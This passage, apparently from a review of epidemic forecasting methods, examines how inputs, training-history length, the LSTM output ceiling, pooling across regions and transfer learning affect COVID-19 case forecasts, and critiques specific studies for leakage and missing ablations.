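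Population density barely changes during an epidemic, so it cannot help a model of one place learn why cases rise and fall there. In a network trained only on Delhi, the density $d$ is the same in every window. Each gate multiplies it by a weight $w_d$ and adds the result to its existing constant $b$:

$$w_d\, d + b = \text{another constant}.$$

Training could have produced the same constant by adjusting $b$, so the network learns nothing from the extra input.

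A pooled model, which trains on many places together, can use density to compare them. It might learn that cases grow faster in crowded counties after restrictions end. However, it has only one density value per place, so a dataset of 190 countries over 353 days has 67,070 country-days but only 190 densities, and these countries also differ in income, age and testing. National averages can also understate how crowded most people's surroundings are, as in Egypt, where the average includes a large, nearly empty desert.

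Inputs that change over time can help a model of a single place, but the forecaster may not know their future values.

| Input | Change within one place | Future values known at the time of the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | Almost none | Yes |
| Day of the week and public holidays | On a fixed schedule | Yes |
| Weather | Daily | Approximately, for the next several days |
| Lockdown level | In steps | Only if the government has announced it |
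| Vaccination rate | Gradual | Approximately |
| Mobility | Daily | No |

A forecaster can either use only past mobility data or forecast mobility separately and accept the added error. A researcher testing a model on old data can also give it the mobility figures for the test period, but the result is then not a true forecast, because nobody could have had those figures in advance.

The best way to measure an input's value is an ablation, which compares the same model with and without that input on the same days. Comparing a neural network that uses mobility data with an ARIMA model that doesn't is much less informative, because both the method and the inputs differ. An ablation can also show that an input makes forecasts worse, as neighbouring-state data did for Delhi in Chandra and colleagues' study. Researchers should average many runs of each version when testing neural networks.

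### A Bi-LSTM for 190 countries

In one of the broadest experiments, researchers trained a separate Bi-LSTM for each of 190 countries. Each network used 30 days of data to forecast daily cases 14 days later. They collected 24 variables, including cases, deaths, tests, estimated reproduction numbers, flights, Google mobility data, school closures and stay-at-home orders. They trained the networks on data from 22 January 2020 to 8 January 2021 and tested them on data from 9 to 31 January 2021.

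They compared two versions of the Bi-LSTM with an ARIMA model that used only daily cases. The larger version used every variable except a smoothed reproduction number. The smaller one included that number but left out cumulative cases, recoveries, the unsmoothed reproduction number, testing and international travel controls. The percentages in the table are errors in each country's total cases over the test period, for the 84 countries with more than 10,000 cases in that time.

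| Measure | Larger Bi-LSTM | Smaller Bi-LSTM | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median MAE, all 190 countries | 157 cases a day | 150 | 130 |
| Median error in total cases | 33% | 34% | 32% |
| Range for the middle half of countries | 18% to 59% | 16% to 66% | 11% to 53% |
| Largest error | 166% | 191% | 462% |

ARIMA was slightly more accurate in the typical country, despite having no policy, mobility or flight data. Its largest error was much worse, which the researchers took as evidence that more variables and machine learning can limit extreme errors. They may be right, but each model's largest error comes from a single country. An ARIMA forecast can go far wrong when it extends a brief surge, and taking logarithms or damping the trend might have prevented this without extra inputs.

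The total-case errors also understate how far off the daily forecasts were. If a model forecasts 500 cases too many on one day and 500 too few on the next, the errors cancel out in the total.

The two Bi-LSTMs were about equally accurate, so the variables missing from the smaller version probably added little. The comparison doesn't show whether data on mobility, flights and most of the policy measures helped, because both versions included them. A third version with only past cases would have been a better test.

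The networks may have had too little data to use so many inputs. A 30-day window with 23 variables contains 690 numbers, but 353 days of training data provide only 310 windows with a known outcome 14 days later, and these overlap heavily. The researchers also replaced missing values with zero. In Google's mobility data, zero means that movement was at its pre-pandemic level, so a gap during a lockdown would look like a sudden return to normal movement.

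Even with policy data, the larger Bi-LSTM predicted that cases in Czechia and the UK would keep rising when they were about to fall.

### Mobility data in Egypt

Nosier, El-Shobaky and Salah (2022) found in *Comparing Econometrics Approach Vs. Deep Learning Approach in Forecasting Covid-19 Infections* that an LSTM without mobility data forecast infections slightly better than a linear regression with it. The regression, an autoregressive distributed lag model (ARDL), used past cases and changes in the time people spent at workplaces, in parks and at home. They trained the models on data from 2 March to 31 December 2020 and forecast the next 79 days.

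Their errors are in the natural logarithm of daily cases, so the published percentages are much smaller than the percentage errors in actual cases. For example, the LSTM's MAPE was 1.2%. At 600 cases a day, the logarithm is about 6.4, and 1.2% of that is 0.08, which means an error of about 8% in cases. The table converts the average errors in the same way.

| Model | Inputs | MAE in logarithms | Equivalent factor in cases |
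|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Past cases | 0.456 | 1.58 |
| ARDL | Past cases and mobility | 0.121 | 1.13 |
| LSTM | Past cases | 0.081 | 1.08 |

ARDL and ARIMA are both linear, but the mobility data may not explain why ARDL did so much better. The ARIMA model used no differencing, so its long-range forecasts drift back towards the average of the training period, which alone could have caused a large error over 79 days. ARDL probably also used the actual mobility figures for January to March 2021, which a forecaster on 31 December would not have had.

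Nosier and colleagues tried adding mobility and temperature data to the LSTM and report that this did not greatly improve its accuracy. They also found that ARDL forecast better without temperature and the statistically insignificant mobility measures. They give no error figures for either comparison.

The LSTM's lead over ARDL is also uncertain. Nosier and colleagues tried input windows of 1 to 15 days and kept the one with the lowest error, without describing a separate validation period. They write that the LSTM used its own forecasts as inputs, yet its error was smallest in March, at about 2% of daily cases. This is surprising for a forecast from the end of December, and would be easier to explain if the network had received the true counts during the test.

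Khalifa, Mawgoud and colleagues (2023), in *A COVID-19 Infection Prediction Model in Egypt Based on Deep Learning*, gave their LSTM Google's mobility figures for pharmacies, parks, transit, workplaces and homes instead of past case counts. They had 700 days of data, ending on 14 January 2022, and held back the last three days for one test and the last seven for another. The RMSE was 36 cases for the three-day test and 61 for the seven-day test.

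They also report 96.69% "accuracy" over three days, but this figure is the squared correlation between the forecast and actual counts, so a forecast that was always twice the true number would score 100%. Three days are also far too few for this measure, because two unrelated sets of three normally distributed random values have a squared correlation at least this high about 12% of the time. Over seven days, the score fell to 72.71%.

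Khalifa and colleagues didn't run a persistence forecast or a version of the network that used past cases as input, so their results don't show that mobility data improved the forecasts. Their design also seems to match each day's mobility with the same day's cases. If so, the network needed mobility figures from the days it was supposed to forecast.

### Weather and mobility in Ontario

Silver and Digamarthi provide a clearer test of mobility data, although only for decision trees. They modelled daily cases in four areas in and around Toronto with a combined population of about 5.8 million. The inputs included Facebook movement data, public health restrictions, temperature, outdoor and indoor humidity, the day of the year and the average age of new cases.

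The trees fitted a separate linear regression at the end of each branch. They were trained on data from 1 March to 31 October 2020 and forecast one day ahead from 1 November to 2 December. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in cases per day. The versions without mobility data or the day of the year apparently also lacked past case counts.

| Inputs | 7 days of past data | 14 days of past data |
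|---|---|---|
| Everything, including past cases | 51 | 43 |
| Everything except past cases | 61 | 53 |
| Also without mobility | 71 | 79 |
| Also without day of the year | 218 | 328 |
| Also without both | 81 | 149 |
| Persistence | 88 | 88 |

When the day of the year was also an input, adding mobility data cut the error by 14% for trees with seven days of input and by 33% for those with 14 days. Without the day of the year, adding mobility data more than doubled the error. The relationship between mobility and cases changed during 2020. In summer, people moved more and cases were low, while in autumn mobility fell slowly and cases rose sharply. A tree that learned from the summer data that more movement goes with fewer cases would have made large errors in November.

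Silver and Digamarthi suggest that rising cases led to restrictions, which then reduced mobility. A forecasting model can use mobility data without separating cause from effect, as long as the relationship between mobility and cases lasts. If people stop reducing their movement when cases rise, a model trained on their earlier behaviour will make worse forecasts.

The day of the year is a questionable input because the data covered only ten months. Within a single year it only increases, and every test day had a higher value than any training day. The trees could use it to extend the autumn rise, but they could not have learned a yearly cycle from it.

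The same problem affects the weather data. Temperature had a correlation of −0.47 with cases ten days later, and indoor humidity −0.30 with cases six days later. Both fell in autumn as cases rose, but people also spent less time outdoors, and one autumn of data is not enough to separate these effects. Silver and Digamarthi recommend keeping indoor humidity at 30% to 50% in busy public buildings and cite other research in support, but their own forecasts are weak evidence for this advice.

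The LSTM was retrained every two weeks and tested on five successive fortnights from 15 October to 24 December, which is a better design than a single train-test split. Its average MAPE for the next day's cases was 8.8%, compared with 14.0% for persistence forecasts and 10.5% for tree-based forecasts.

When the target was the seven-day average, the LSTM did slightly worse than persistence, with a MAPE of 1.9% compared with 1.7%. Averaging removes the weekly cycle and much of the daily noise, so the LSTM may have beaten persistence on daily counts mainly by smoothing these out, which it could have done without weather or mobility data. Silver and Digamarthi did not test the LSTM without those data.

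Their forecasts would also have been difficult to make in real time. They dated each case by its estimated start date rather than the date it was reported. Many cases that began on a given day would have been unknown that evening, so the latest counts in the input window would have been incomplete.

Weather may matter more in longer-range forecasts. According to Chandra and colleagues, Bhimala and colleagues found that weather data improved an LSTM's medium- and long-range forecasts for Indian states. The same difficulty arises with these forecasts if the training data contains only one example of each season.

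### Symptoms, searches and doctor visits

Mobility and weather may affect how many people become infected. Other data can reveal infections that have already happened but are not yet in the official counts. Someone who loses their sense of smell may search for the symptom online, then visit a doctor, and only later appear as a confirmed case. These signals give less advance warning than a change in behaviour, but they are more directly connected to cases.

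In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) ran the most careful of these experiments. They tested five signals: three measures of COVID-related doctor visits from insurance claims, a Facebook survey asking whether people knew someone who was ill, and Google searches about loss of smell or taste. They forecast the seven-day average of cases per 100,000 people in 306 US hospital regions, 7 to 21 days ahead.

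Their basic model was a linear regression on the current case rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. The extended version added the same three values of one signal. For region $\ell$, day $t$ and a forecast $a$ days ahead, it estimated each quantile $\tau$ as

$$Q_\tau(Y_{\ell,t+a}) = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j Y_{\ell,t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j X_{\ell,t-7j}.$$

Here $Y$ is the case rate and $X$ is the added signal. Setting every $\gamma_j$ to zero gives the basic model, so the two models differ only in the added signal. A signal adds three coefficients for each quantile and horizon, whereas one extra input adds 128 weights to an LSTM with 32 units.

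McDonald and colleagues refitted the models for every forecast date from 9 June to 31 December 2020, each time using only the latest 21 days of data. Training on all the regions together gave them 6,426 examples per fit. Except for the Google searches, they used the data as it stood on each forecast date. Insurance claims data arrived three to five days late and kept changing for weeks as more claims came in, so a test with the final figures would have made claims look more useful than they were at the time.

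All five signals improved the forecasts overall. They also improved predictions of hotspots, which McDonald and colleagues defined as regions where cases had risen by at least 25% in a week. In their evaluation of the US hub, Lopez and colleagues call such gains from searches, claims and surveys modest. The basic model was not easy to improve because it was already competitive with many of the hub's leading case models.

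The gains were largest when cases were flat or falling. Only the Google search data notably improved forecasts when cases were rising, which is when forecasters most need help. However, this was the only signal that McDonald and colleagues used without its real delay, even though Google published the data at least a week late throughout 2020. They argue that the delay was avoidable, which is reasonable for planning future systems, but a forecaster in 2020 would probably have gained less.

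This experiment shows that extra data can improve forecasts made without a neural network, but not how much an LSTM would gain from the same signals. An LSTM might find patterns that a linear model cannot, but it would have many more weights to estimate from the same data.

Lopez and colleagues report mixed results for virus levels in wastewater, another early signal. Seven of the 26 models in their evaluation used mobility data, but the hub's records are not enough to isolate its effect.

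### Comparing US counties

*Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies* used Facebook and SafeGraph data to represent human interactions within and between US counties. The researchers gave the same sets of inputs to five algorithms, including an LSTM, and tested them on the last 14 weeks of data, holding out one week at a time. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, did better than the LSTM.

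With either source of interaction data, the resulting model beat the hub's persistence baseline on average at horizons of two to four weeks. The best version also beat the hub's ensemble at three and four weeks, when interaction data should be most useful. But the model differed from the baseline and the ensemble in more than its inputs, so only a version without the interaction data could show how much the data contributed. The LSTM's poorer result also suggests that it had problems besides missing inputs.

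Basheer, Saidi and colleagues (2026) tested information about places more directly in *A one health visual analytics approach for syndromic surveillance*. They used a transformer, a neural network that compares all the values in its input window with one another instead of reading them one at a time. Some versions included spatial embeddings, sets of numbers that represent differences between places.

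Adding this spatial information improved the forecasts. At shorter horizons, the gain was largest when the model was also given information about time, but at 21 days the spatial information did best on its own. This suggests that adding every available input isn't always best.

Basheer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate model of COVID-19 hospital admissions in Oklahoma. Wastewater data helped when combined with environmental and animal-health data. The value of data on illness in cats and dogs depended on the species and the model's other inputs.

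### Policy and variant information in language models

An LSTM needs numerical inputs and past examples to learn how those inputs relate to case counts. A government order to close restaurants might become a change from 2 to 3 on a scale of restrictions, which loses most of the detail. A new variant is even harder to account for, because the training data contains no earlier wave of it.

Large language models can take such information as text. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling (2025)*, a review, describes PandemicLLM, which combines public health policies, genetic data on variants, and local epidemic data. Its developers converted these into text prompts and trained the model further on the outcomes. A policy can be announced before it takes effect, so the announcement could signal a change that does not yet show in case or mobility data. Genetic data takes longer to become available because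 laboratories first have to collect and sequence samples.

PandemicLLM forecasts the trend in hospital admissions one and three weeks ahead, choosing from ordered categories instead of predicting a number. Its scores are therefore not comparable with an LSTM's error in cases. One of its measures, the ranked probability score, takes account of how far apart the categories are:

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_k (F_k - O_k)^2.$$

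Here $F_k$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is in category $k$ or a lower one, and $O_k$ is 1 if the outcome is in one of those categories and 0 otherwise. Suppose the categories are "fall", "stable" and "rise", and admissions rise. A forecast that gives 60% to "stable" and 40% to "rise" scores 0.36. One that gives 60% to "fall" and 40% to "rise" scores 0.72, which is worse. The score suits trends, but a correct forecast of "rise" may still leave a hospital uncertain how many beds it will need.

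In *EpiLLM*, Gong, Zheng and Gu (2025) adapted a language model to forecast from case counts and mobility data. The model predicts the next value in the epidemic the way it would predict the next word in a sentence. They report that it significantly outperformed existing models on COVID-19 data, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the mobility data, the language model or the training method.

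When a language model is tested on a past epidemic, the text used to train the original model may also include later accounts of the pandemic, such as articles about when Omicron arrived and how quickly it spread. In a test on the winter of 2021, the model could then forecast better by using information that nobody had at the time, even if the researchers removed every later case count from its inputs. An LSTM trained only on earlier counts does not have this problem, and testing the language model on an outbreak that began after its training text ends would avoid it.

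## Studies of how much training history a neural forecast needs

Waiting for more data doesn't always improve a neural network's forecasts, because a longer series may not contain more of what the network needs to learn, and in an epidemic the oldest data can go out of date. Researchers who got poor forecasts still often blamed a lack of data.

### Days, waves and conditions

The two-layer LSTM that Chandra and colleagues used for India has 12,804 weights, including its output layer. Each training example spans 15 days, so the 396 days of training data contain 382 examples if a new example starts each day. The model therefore has about 34 weights per training example.

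Even 382 overstates the amount of information, because case counts change slowly and each day largely repeats the one before. For a simple correlated series of $n$ values, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent values is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between one day and the next. With 396 days and a correlation of 0.95, the result is about 10. The formula is meant for estimating an average, not for training a network, and 0.95 is only an illustration, but it gives an idea of how much the overlap matters.

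Besides the number of days in the training history, the number of separate waves matters, as does the range of conditions, such as case levels, variants, restrictions and immunity. In India, these three measures did not increase together.

| End of training data | Days since 15 April 2020 | Waves | Highest daily count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2020 | 169 | One rise, just past its peak | 97,894 |
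| 31 January 2021 | 292 | One | 97,894 |
| 15 May 2021 | 396 | About one and a half | 401,078 |
| 27 September 2021 | 531 | Two | 401,078 |

The series grew 73% longer between October and January, but the added data covered only the decline of the first wave. The next 104 days added a second rise, the Delta variant and counts four times as high.

Extra days within a wave can help a network learn the weekly reporting cycle or how much the count usually changes from one day to the next, but they add little information about how waves peak, because each wave has only one main peak. Chandra and colleagues call their data "highly biased" because it has only two major peaks.

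### Why a network can have more weights than examples

A model with more weights than examples may be able to fit every example exactly, including the random noise, and then forecast badly. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) notes that large networks can fit image datasets almost perfectly even when the labels are random, but adds that time series may be different.

Training usually stops well short of a perfect fit. The weights start small, and the tanh function is almost linear for small inputs (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, while tanh(2) is 0.96). The network therefore starts as a nearly linear model and becomes more flexible as training increases the weights.

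Early stopping ends this process before the network fits too much noise. *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting* (2026), which uses two weeks of data to forecast the next two weeks of daily cases, gives a typical rule. Training stops once the error on separate validation data has not fallen for 20 passes through the training data, or after 300 passes in any case. The same paper uses weight decay, which penalises large weights:

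$$\text{loss} = \text{forecast error} + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2.$$

Its weight decay is only $10^{-8}$, so early stopping probably does more to limit overfitting. Chandra and colleagues used dropout, which also limits it.

None of these methods can make up for conditions absent from the data. Suppose two networks make identical forecasts whenever cases are below 100,000 a day, but at 300,000 one predicts a rise and the other a fall. If the training and validation data stay below 100,000, both networks have the same error, so early stopping gives no basis for choosing between them.

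Early stopping also leaves less data for training, because it requires a validation set. If Chandra and colleagues had set aside the last 20% of their training period for validation, they would have lost 79 days, starting on 26 February 2021. That would have removed most of the second wave from training.

### The ceiling on an LSTM's forecasts

As noted earlier, the weights of an LSTM's output layer set an upper limit on its forecasts. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derive this limit for networks that predict river flow. With $n$ units whose outputs are $h_i$, output weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, the forecast is

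$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i h_i.$$

Each $h_i$ lies between −1 and 1. The forecast is highest when every unit with a positive weight is close to 1 and every unit with a negative weight is close to −1, so

$$\hat{y} < b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

Suppose a network has 32 units, each with an output weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and a constant of 0.1. Its forecasts cannot exceed $0.1 + 32 \times 0.05 = 1.7$. If the researcher divided the Indian counts by the first wave's peak of 97,894, this limit is about 166,000 cases a day. The second wave reached 401,078, or 4.1 on the same scale. Training on the first wave alone would be unlikely to make the weights large enough to forecast 4.1, because no target was above 1. Forecasts would usually level off well below the limit, since reaching it would require all 32 units to be at their extremes at once.

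Dividing the data by the highest value in the training period is the right approach because it avoids leakage from the test data, although a record wave will then fall outside the range of the training data. *Mobility-based prediction of SARS-CoV-2 spreading* (2021) does this for an LSTM that forecasts how many intensive care beds COVID-19 patients occupy in Italian regions, and applies the same scale to the test data.

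To measure how often the ceiling matters for rivers, Kratzert and colleagues trained separate LSTMs for 531 US river basins, on nine years of daily data each, and compared them with LSTMs trained on all the basins together. In a separate ten-year test period, more than 6,000 measured flows were above the ceiling of the network for their own basin, while only 10 were above the ceiling of the pooled model. The 6,000 flows were about 0.3% of the test data, but they included floods, the events people most need to predict.

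Each single-basin network had about eight times as many training days as the Indian LSTM. To limit overfitting, Kratzert and colleagues had also used validation data to choose the dropout rate and the best point in training for every basin. Neither the longer history nor these precautions removed the problem. Forecasting river flow differs from forecasting an epidemic, partly because the network receives rainfall as an input, but the formula for the ceiling applies to any LSTM with the same output layer.

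An LSTM may be unable to predict values as high as those in its training data. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained LSTMs on ten years of data from 196 Swiss river catchments. The highest flow in the training data was 183 mm a day, but the LSTMs could predict no more than 73 mm. This is likely because such floods are so rare that missing them adds little to the average error that training minimizes.

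Baste and colleagues then gave the networks artificial rainstorms of increasing size. As the storms grew, the networks predicted that a smaller share of the rain would run off into the river. This did not happen in a model that combined an LSTM with hydrological equations. Forecasts levelled off partly because the gates stopped new rainfall from entering the cell state, even though the cells had not reached their limits. More units or more varied training data could reduce the problem but did not reliably solve it.

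One way around the ceiling is to forecast the growth rate instead of the count. If the highest growth a network can forecast is 10% a day, then starting from India's first peak it could still reach

$$97{,}894 \times 1.1^{14} \approx 372{,}000$$

cases a day after two weeks. This moves the limit from the size of a wave to its speed. A variant that spreads faster than any earlier one could still exceed it.

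### Experiments that change the length of a series

The most direct way to study the effect of scarce data is to train the same models on short and long versions of the same series. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares did this in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019). They were responding to an influential 2018 comparison by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, in which simple statistical methods beat machine learning, including an LSTM, on 1,045 monthly series. None of those series had more than 144 observations, and Cerqueira and colleagues suspected that this was too few for machine learning.

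They collected 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained ten methods on the first 18 values and forecast the next one. They then added the true value to the training data and repeated this until the end of the series. At each step, they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 10 and averaged the ranks over the 90 series. They also ran a version that forecast the next 18 values each time.

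The statistical methods did better with up to 144 observations. With more, the machine learning methods did better in one-step forecasts and about as well in forecasts of the next 18 values. The table gives the average rank of five of the methods over all training lengths.

| Method | Type | One step ahead | 18 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based regression | Machine learning | 5.11 | 4.95 |
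| ARIMA | Statistical | 5.26 | 4.77 |
| Exponential smoothing | Statistical | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| Random forest | Machine learning | 5.39 | 5.74 |
| Seasonal persistence | Statistical | 6.28 | 6.98 |

In one-step forecasts, most of the methods differ little, with average ranks close to the 5.5 that each would have if all ten were equally good. Seasonal persistence, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, did so badly that it made the statistical methods look worse as a group. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without it and reached the same main conclusion.

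Cerqueira and colleagues marked 144 days because it was the longest length in the earlier study. They did not estimate an exact crossover point or test any neural networks, so their work does not establish 144 days as the minimum for an LSTM. One of their machine learning methods was a form of linear regression, so the comparison is not purely between simple and flexible models. They write that the amount of data needed depends on the problem and the method, and do not claim that 1,000 observations is enough.

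The training set lengths in the experiment are still useful for judging COVID-19 forecasts. The Johns Hopkins series reached its 144th day on 13 June 2020, so most papers from the first months used data in the range where statistical methods did better. The entire series has just over 1,100 daily values, slightly more than the longest training set in the experiment.

*ProbTS* (2023), a benchmark of forecasting methods, found no significant correlation between the length or total size of a dataset and how much a model improved on a GRU. Datasets differ in many ways besides length, so this is weaker evidence about length than an experiment that shortens the same series. Deep learning also clearly beat ARIMA and exponential smoothing in the benchmark's tests.

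Modern benchmarks also tend to use far more data than an epidemic provides. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) selected datasets with more than 20 series and over 5,000 time steps. Collecting that many daily case counts would take nearly 14 years.

*Forecasting Daily COVID-19 Related Calls in VA Health Care System* (2021) tested how the length of the training history affected forecasts of calls to medical centres for US veterans. The researchers kept the same 30 test days, ending on 27 July 2020, and shortened the training history from 179 days to 90, 60 and 30 by dropping the oldest data. The 90-day history starts on 30 March and includes the US peak in April, but the 60-day history starts on 29 April and misses it. Any difference in results between these two could come from having fewer days or from losing the only earlier peak.

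*Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) used simulated data to separate the effect of the number of series from the effect of their length, varying each independently for recurrent networks and several simpler models. A similar experiment for epidemics could hold the number of days constant while changing the number of waves.

### ARIMA and TBATS against DeepAR and N-BEATS

An early COVID-19 comparison is often treated as evidence that neural networks need more data. Papastefanopoulos, Linardatos and Kotsiantis (2020) forecast active cases as a percentage of the population in the ten countries with the most confirmed cases. They had 104 days of data for each country, up to 4 May 2020, and used 72 for training, 25 for validation and the last seven for testing.

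Two of the six methods were neural networks. DeepAR uses an LSTM to forecast a range of possible outcomes, and N-BEATS uses stacks of ordinary, non-recurrent layers to separate a trend from repeating cycles. The other methods were ARIMA, Holt-Winters smoothing, Prophet and TBATS. TBATS extends exponential smoothing by describing cycles with sine and cosine waves, transforming the data to even out its variation, and modeling the remaining errors with ARMA.

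TBATS had the lowest error in Spain, the UK, Germany and Iran, and ARIMA had the lowest in the US, Italy and Russia. Holt-Winters was best in Turkey, DeepAR in Brazil and N-BEATS in France. Across the ten countries, TBATS was significantly better than DeepAR (p = 0.001) and N-BEATS (p = 0.012), but not than ARIMA or Holt-Winters.

Papastefanopoulos and colleagues attribute the neural networks' poor results to a lack of data. This is plausible because the networks had only 72 days of training data, but the researchers did not repeat the test with longer or shorter series. Brazil fits this explanation poorly, because DeepAR did best there even though the country confirmed its first case only in late February and so had one of the shortest useful histories.

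The significance tests may also overstate the evidence. They treat the ten countries as separate tests, but all ten covered the same week, when many of these countries had restrictions in place and their epidemics were slowing. Methods that extend a smooth trend may do well in such a week. Active case counts also depend on reported recoveries, which were unreliable, so some of the forecast errors may have come from changes in reporting.

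*Curse of Small Sample Size in Forecasting of the Active Cases* (2020) compared linear regression, an LSTM and a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network without recurrence) at a range of forecast horizons. None could forecast active cases accurately over the long term, and the researchers blamed the small number of samples. They had already reduced the number of inputs to keep the models simple.

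Linear regression also failed, so it is doubtful that the LSTM's main problem was having too many weights for the data. A regression with a few inputs needs far fewer examples than an LSTM. If both fail at long horizons, past counts may not contain the information needed to forecast that far ahead. A series with several waves might help if the waves followed a common pattern, but the comparison was made too early in the pandemic to test this.

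### When old data misleads

A longer training history helps only if conditions in the older data still resemble current ones. During the pandemic, new variants spread faster, vaccines and earlier infections changed who was susceptible, and changes in testing altered the share of infections that authorities reported. Two weeks of identical case counts could therefore be followed by different counts in 2020 and 2022.

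Suppose that cases rose by 5% a day under an old variant and rise by 12% a day under a new one. A researcher has 300 days of data on the old variant and 30 on the new one, and estimates the growth rate by averaging. Using all 330 days gives

$$\frac{300 \times 5\% + 30 \times 12\%}{330} \approx 5.6\%,$$

which is 6.4 percentage points too low. Using only the latest 30 days gives the right answer on average, but with more noise. If daily growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error is $10/\sqrt{30}$, or about 1.8 points. Discarding 91% of the data makes the estimate much better.

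If the new variant had raised growth by only one percentage point, to 6%, the longer history would have been better, with a typical error of about 1.1 points. In this example, including the old data makes the forecast worse when growth changes by more than about 1.9 points. A forecaster at the start of a new wave rarely knows how large the change is.

An LSTM can do better than a simple average because it can give different forecasts for different input windows. But if cases rose in the same way just before both outcomes, it can't distinguish the variants using counts alone. It would tend to forecast something in between, closer to the older outcome because that has more examples.

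Chharia and colleagues concluded that the errors of real-time US case forecasts increased over the pandemic, even as data accumulated. This is strong evidence that time alone would not make forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't prove that training on old data caused the larger errors. The persistence baseline, which doesn't train on old data for its central forecast, also had larger errors in the later periods than in the first, so the later waves were probably harder to predict. The set of competing teams also changed.

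Forecasters can use a growing window, which keeps all past data, or a sliding window, which drops the oldest day whenever a new one arrives. Cerqueira and colleagues used growing windows throughout, so their finding that machine learning improves with more data depends on the old data staying relevant.

Several US teams prioritised recent data. According to Chharia and colleagues, IEM_MED-CovidProject estimated the reproduction number separately in each sliding window, on the assumption that behaviour could change it quickly. USC-SI_kJalpha, one of the six models that beat the persistence baseline at both the state and national levels, also focused on recent data. Neither model was an LSTM, and they also differed in other ways, so their results can't show how much the choice of window mattered.

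A compromise is to keep the old data but give it less weight in training. A researcher could multiply the error on each example by $0.98^a$, where $a$ is the example's age in days. An example from 34 days ago would then count about half as much as one from today, and one from a year ago less than a thousandth as much. The network would still have some examples of the weekly cycle, but an earlier wave would have almost no influence.

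Training on a sliding window of recent data is particularly difficult for an LSTM that uses data from only one country. McDonald and colleagues trained on the latest 21 days, but they pooled data from 306 US hospital regions. With the same 21 days from India alone, the LSTM of Chandra and colleagues would have had seven overlapping examples to fit its 12,804 weights, and those examples would probably not have covered a complete wave.

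## Training on other outbreaks, other regions and simulated epidemics

If a shortage of data made LSTM forecasts of COVID-19 less accurate, additional relevant data should improve them. Researchers could borrow data from earlier diseases, other places or computer simulations. In transfer learning, a network trains first on borrowed data and then adapts to the series of interest. As with added inputs, the best test is an ablation, but few studies included one, and many also changed the network when they added the borrowed data.

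### An LSTM trained on SARS

In early February 2020, China had only about a month of daily COVID-19 counts. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Modified SEIR and AI prediction of the epidemics trend of COVID-19*, therefore trained an LSTM on data from China's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus. The SARS data ran from April to June, at most 91 days. They also gave the network estimated COVID-19 parameters, including the probability of transmission, the incubation rate and the number of contacts per person. They kept the network simple to limit overfitting.

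The LSTM predicted that new infections would peak on 4 February, at 3,886 a day, and that the epidemic would total 95,811 cases. Mainland China had reported about 83,000 cases by the end of April, so the predicted total was about 15% too high. The team's compartmental model, which used migration data, was further off. It predicted 122,122 cases, and even the lower end of its 95% interval, 89,741, was above the reported count.

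The predicted peak date is not evidence of forecasting skill, because it had already passed when the authors submitted the paper on 27 February, with Chinese data up to 10 February. The compartmental model predicted that new infections would peak on 7 February and that the number of people infected at the same time would peak in late February. Chandra and colleagues use the second date when they criticise the model for missing the real peak, which came in early February. The model's forecast that the outbreak would last until late April was clearly wrong, since the spread had ended by mid-March.

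Yang and colleagues' predicted total was fairly accurate, but they did not compare the network with one trained without SARS data, so the SARS data may not explain the accuracy. SARS also happened to be a good match, because China ended both outbreaks with strict controls. A network trained only on an outbreak that ended within months would probably have predicted a similarly quick end in Canada or the US, where COVID-19 returned in repeated waves.

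### What pooling assumes

A pooled model applies a single rule to all the places it trains on:

$$\hat{y}_{i,t+h} = f(y_{i,t},\, y_{i,t-1},\, \dots,\, y_{i,t-L+1}).$$

Here $i$ is the place, $h$ the forecast horizon and $L$ the length of the input window. The rule $f$ is the same everywhere, so two countries with identical recent counts get identical forecasts. This is reasonable if the counts are on a comparable scale, such as cases per 100,000 people, and if similar recent counts usually lead to similar outcomes. It fails when one country is about to lock down and the other to reopen, unless the model has further inputs that differ between them.

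Pooling greatly increases the number of training examples. With a six-day window, 100 regions with 100 days each provide 9,400 examples instead of 94. However, regions whose epidemics rise and fall together largely repeat one another. If every pair of $N$ regions has the same correlation $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent regions for estimating an average is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

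For 100 regions, the effective number of independent regions is about 2 if the correlation between them is 0.5, and about 17 if it is 0.05. Pooling therefore helps most when the regions' epidemics are weakly correlated.

A country hit late should gain the most from training on other countries' data. At the end of March 2020, few countries had passed a peak, so a pooled network for Canada would have had few examples of one. India's first wave peaked in September, when dozens of countries had already been through a full wave. A network for India could have learned how waves peak from those countries, although many of their peaks followed lockdowns that India might not repeat. The 190-country Bi-LSTM described earlier could not learn from other countries' waves, because the researchers trained a separate network for each country.

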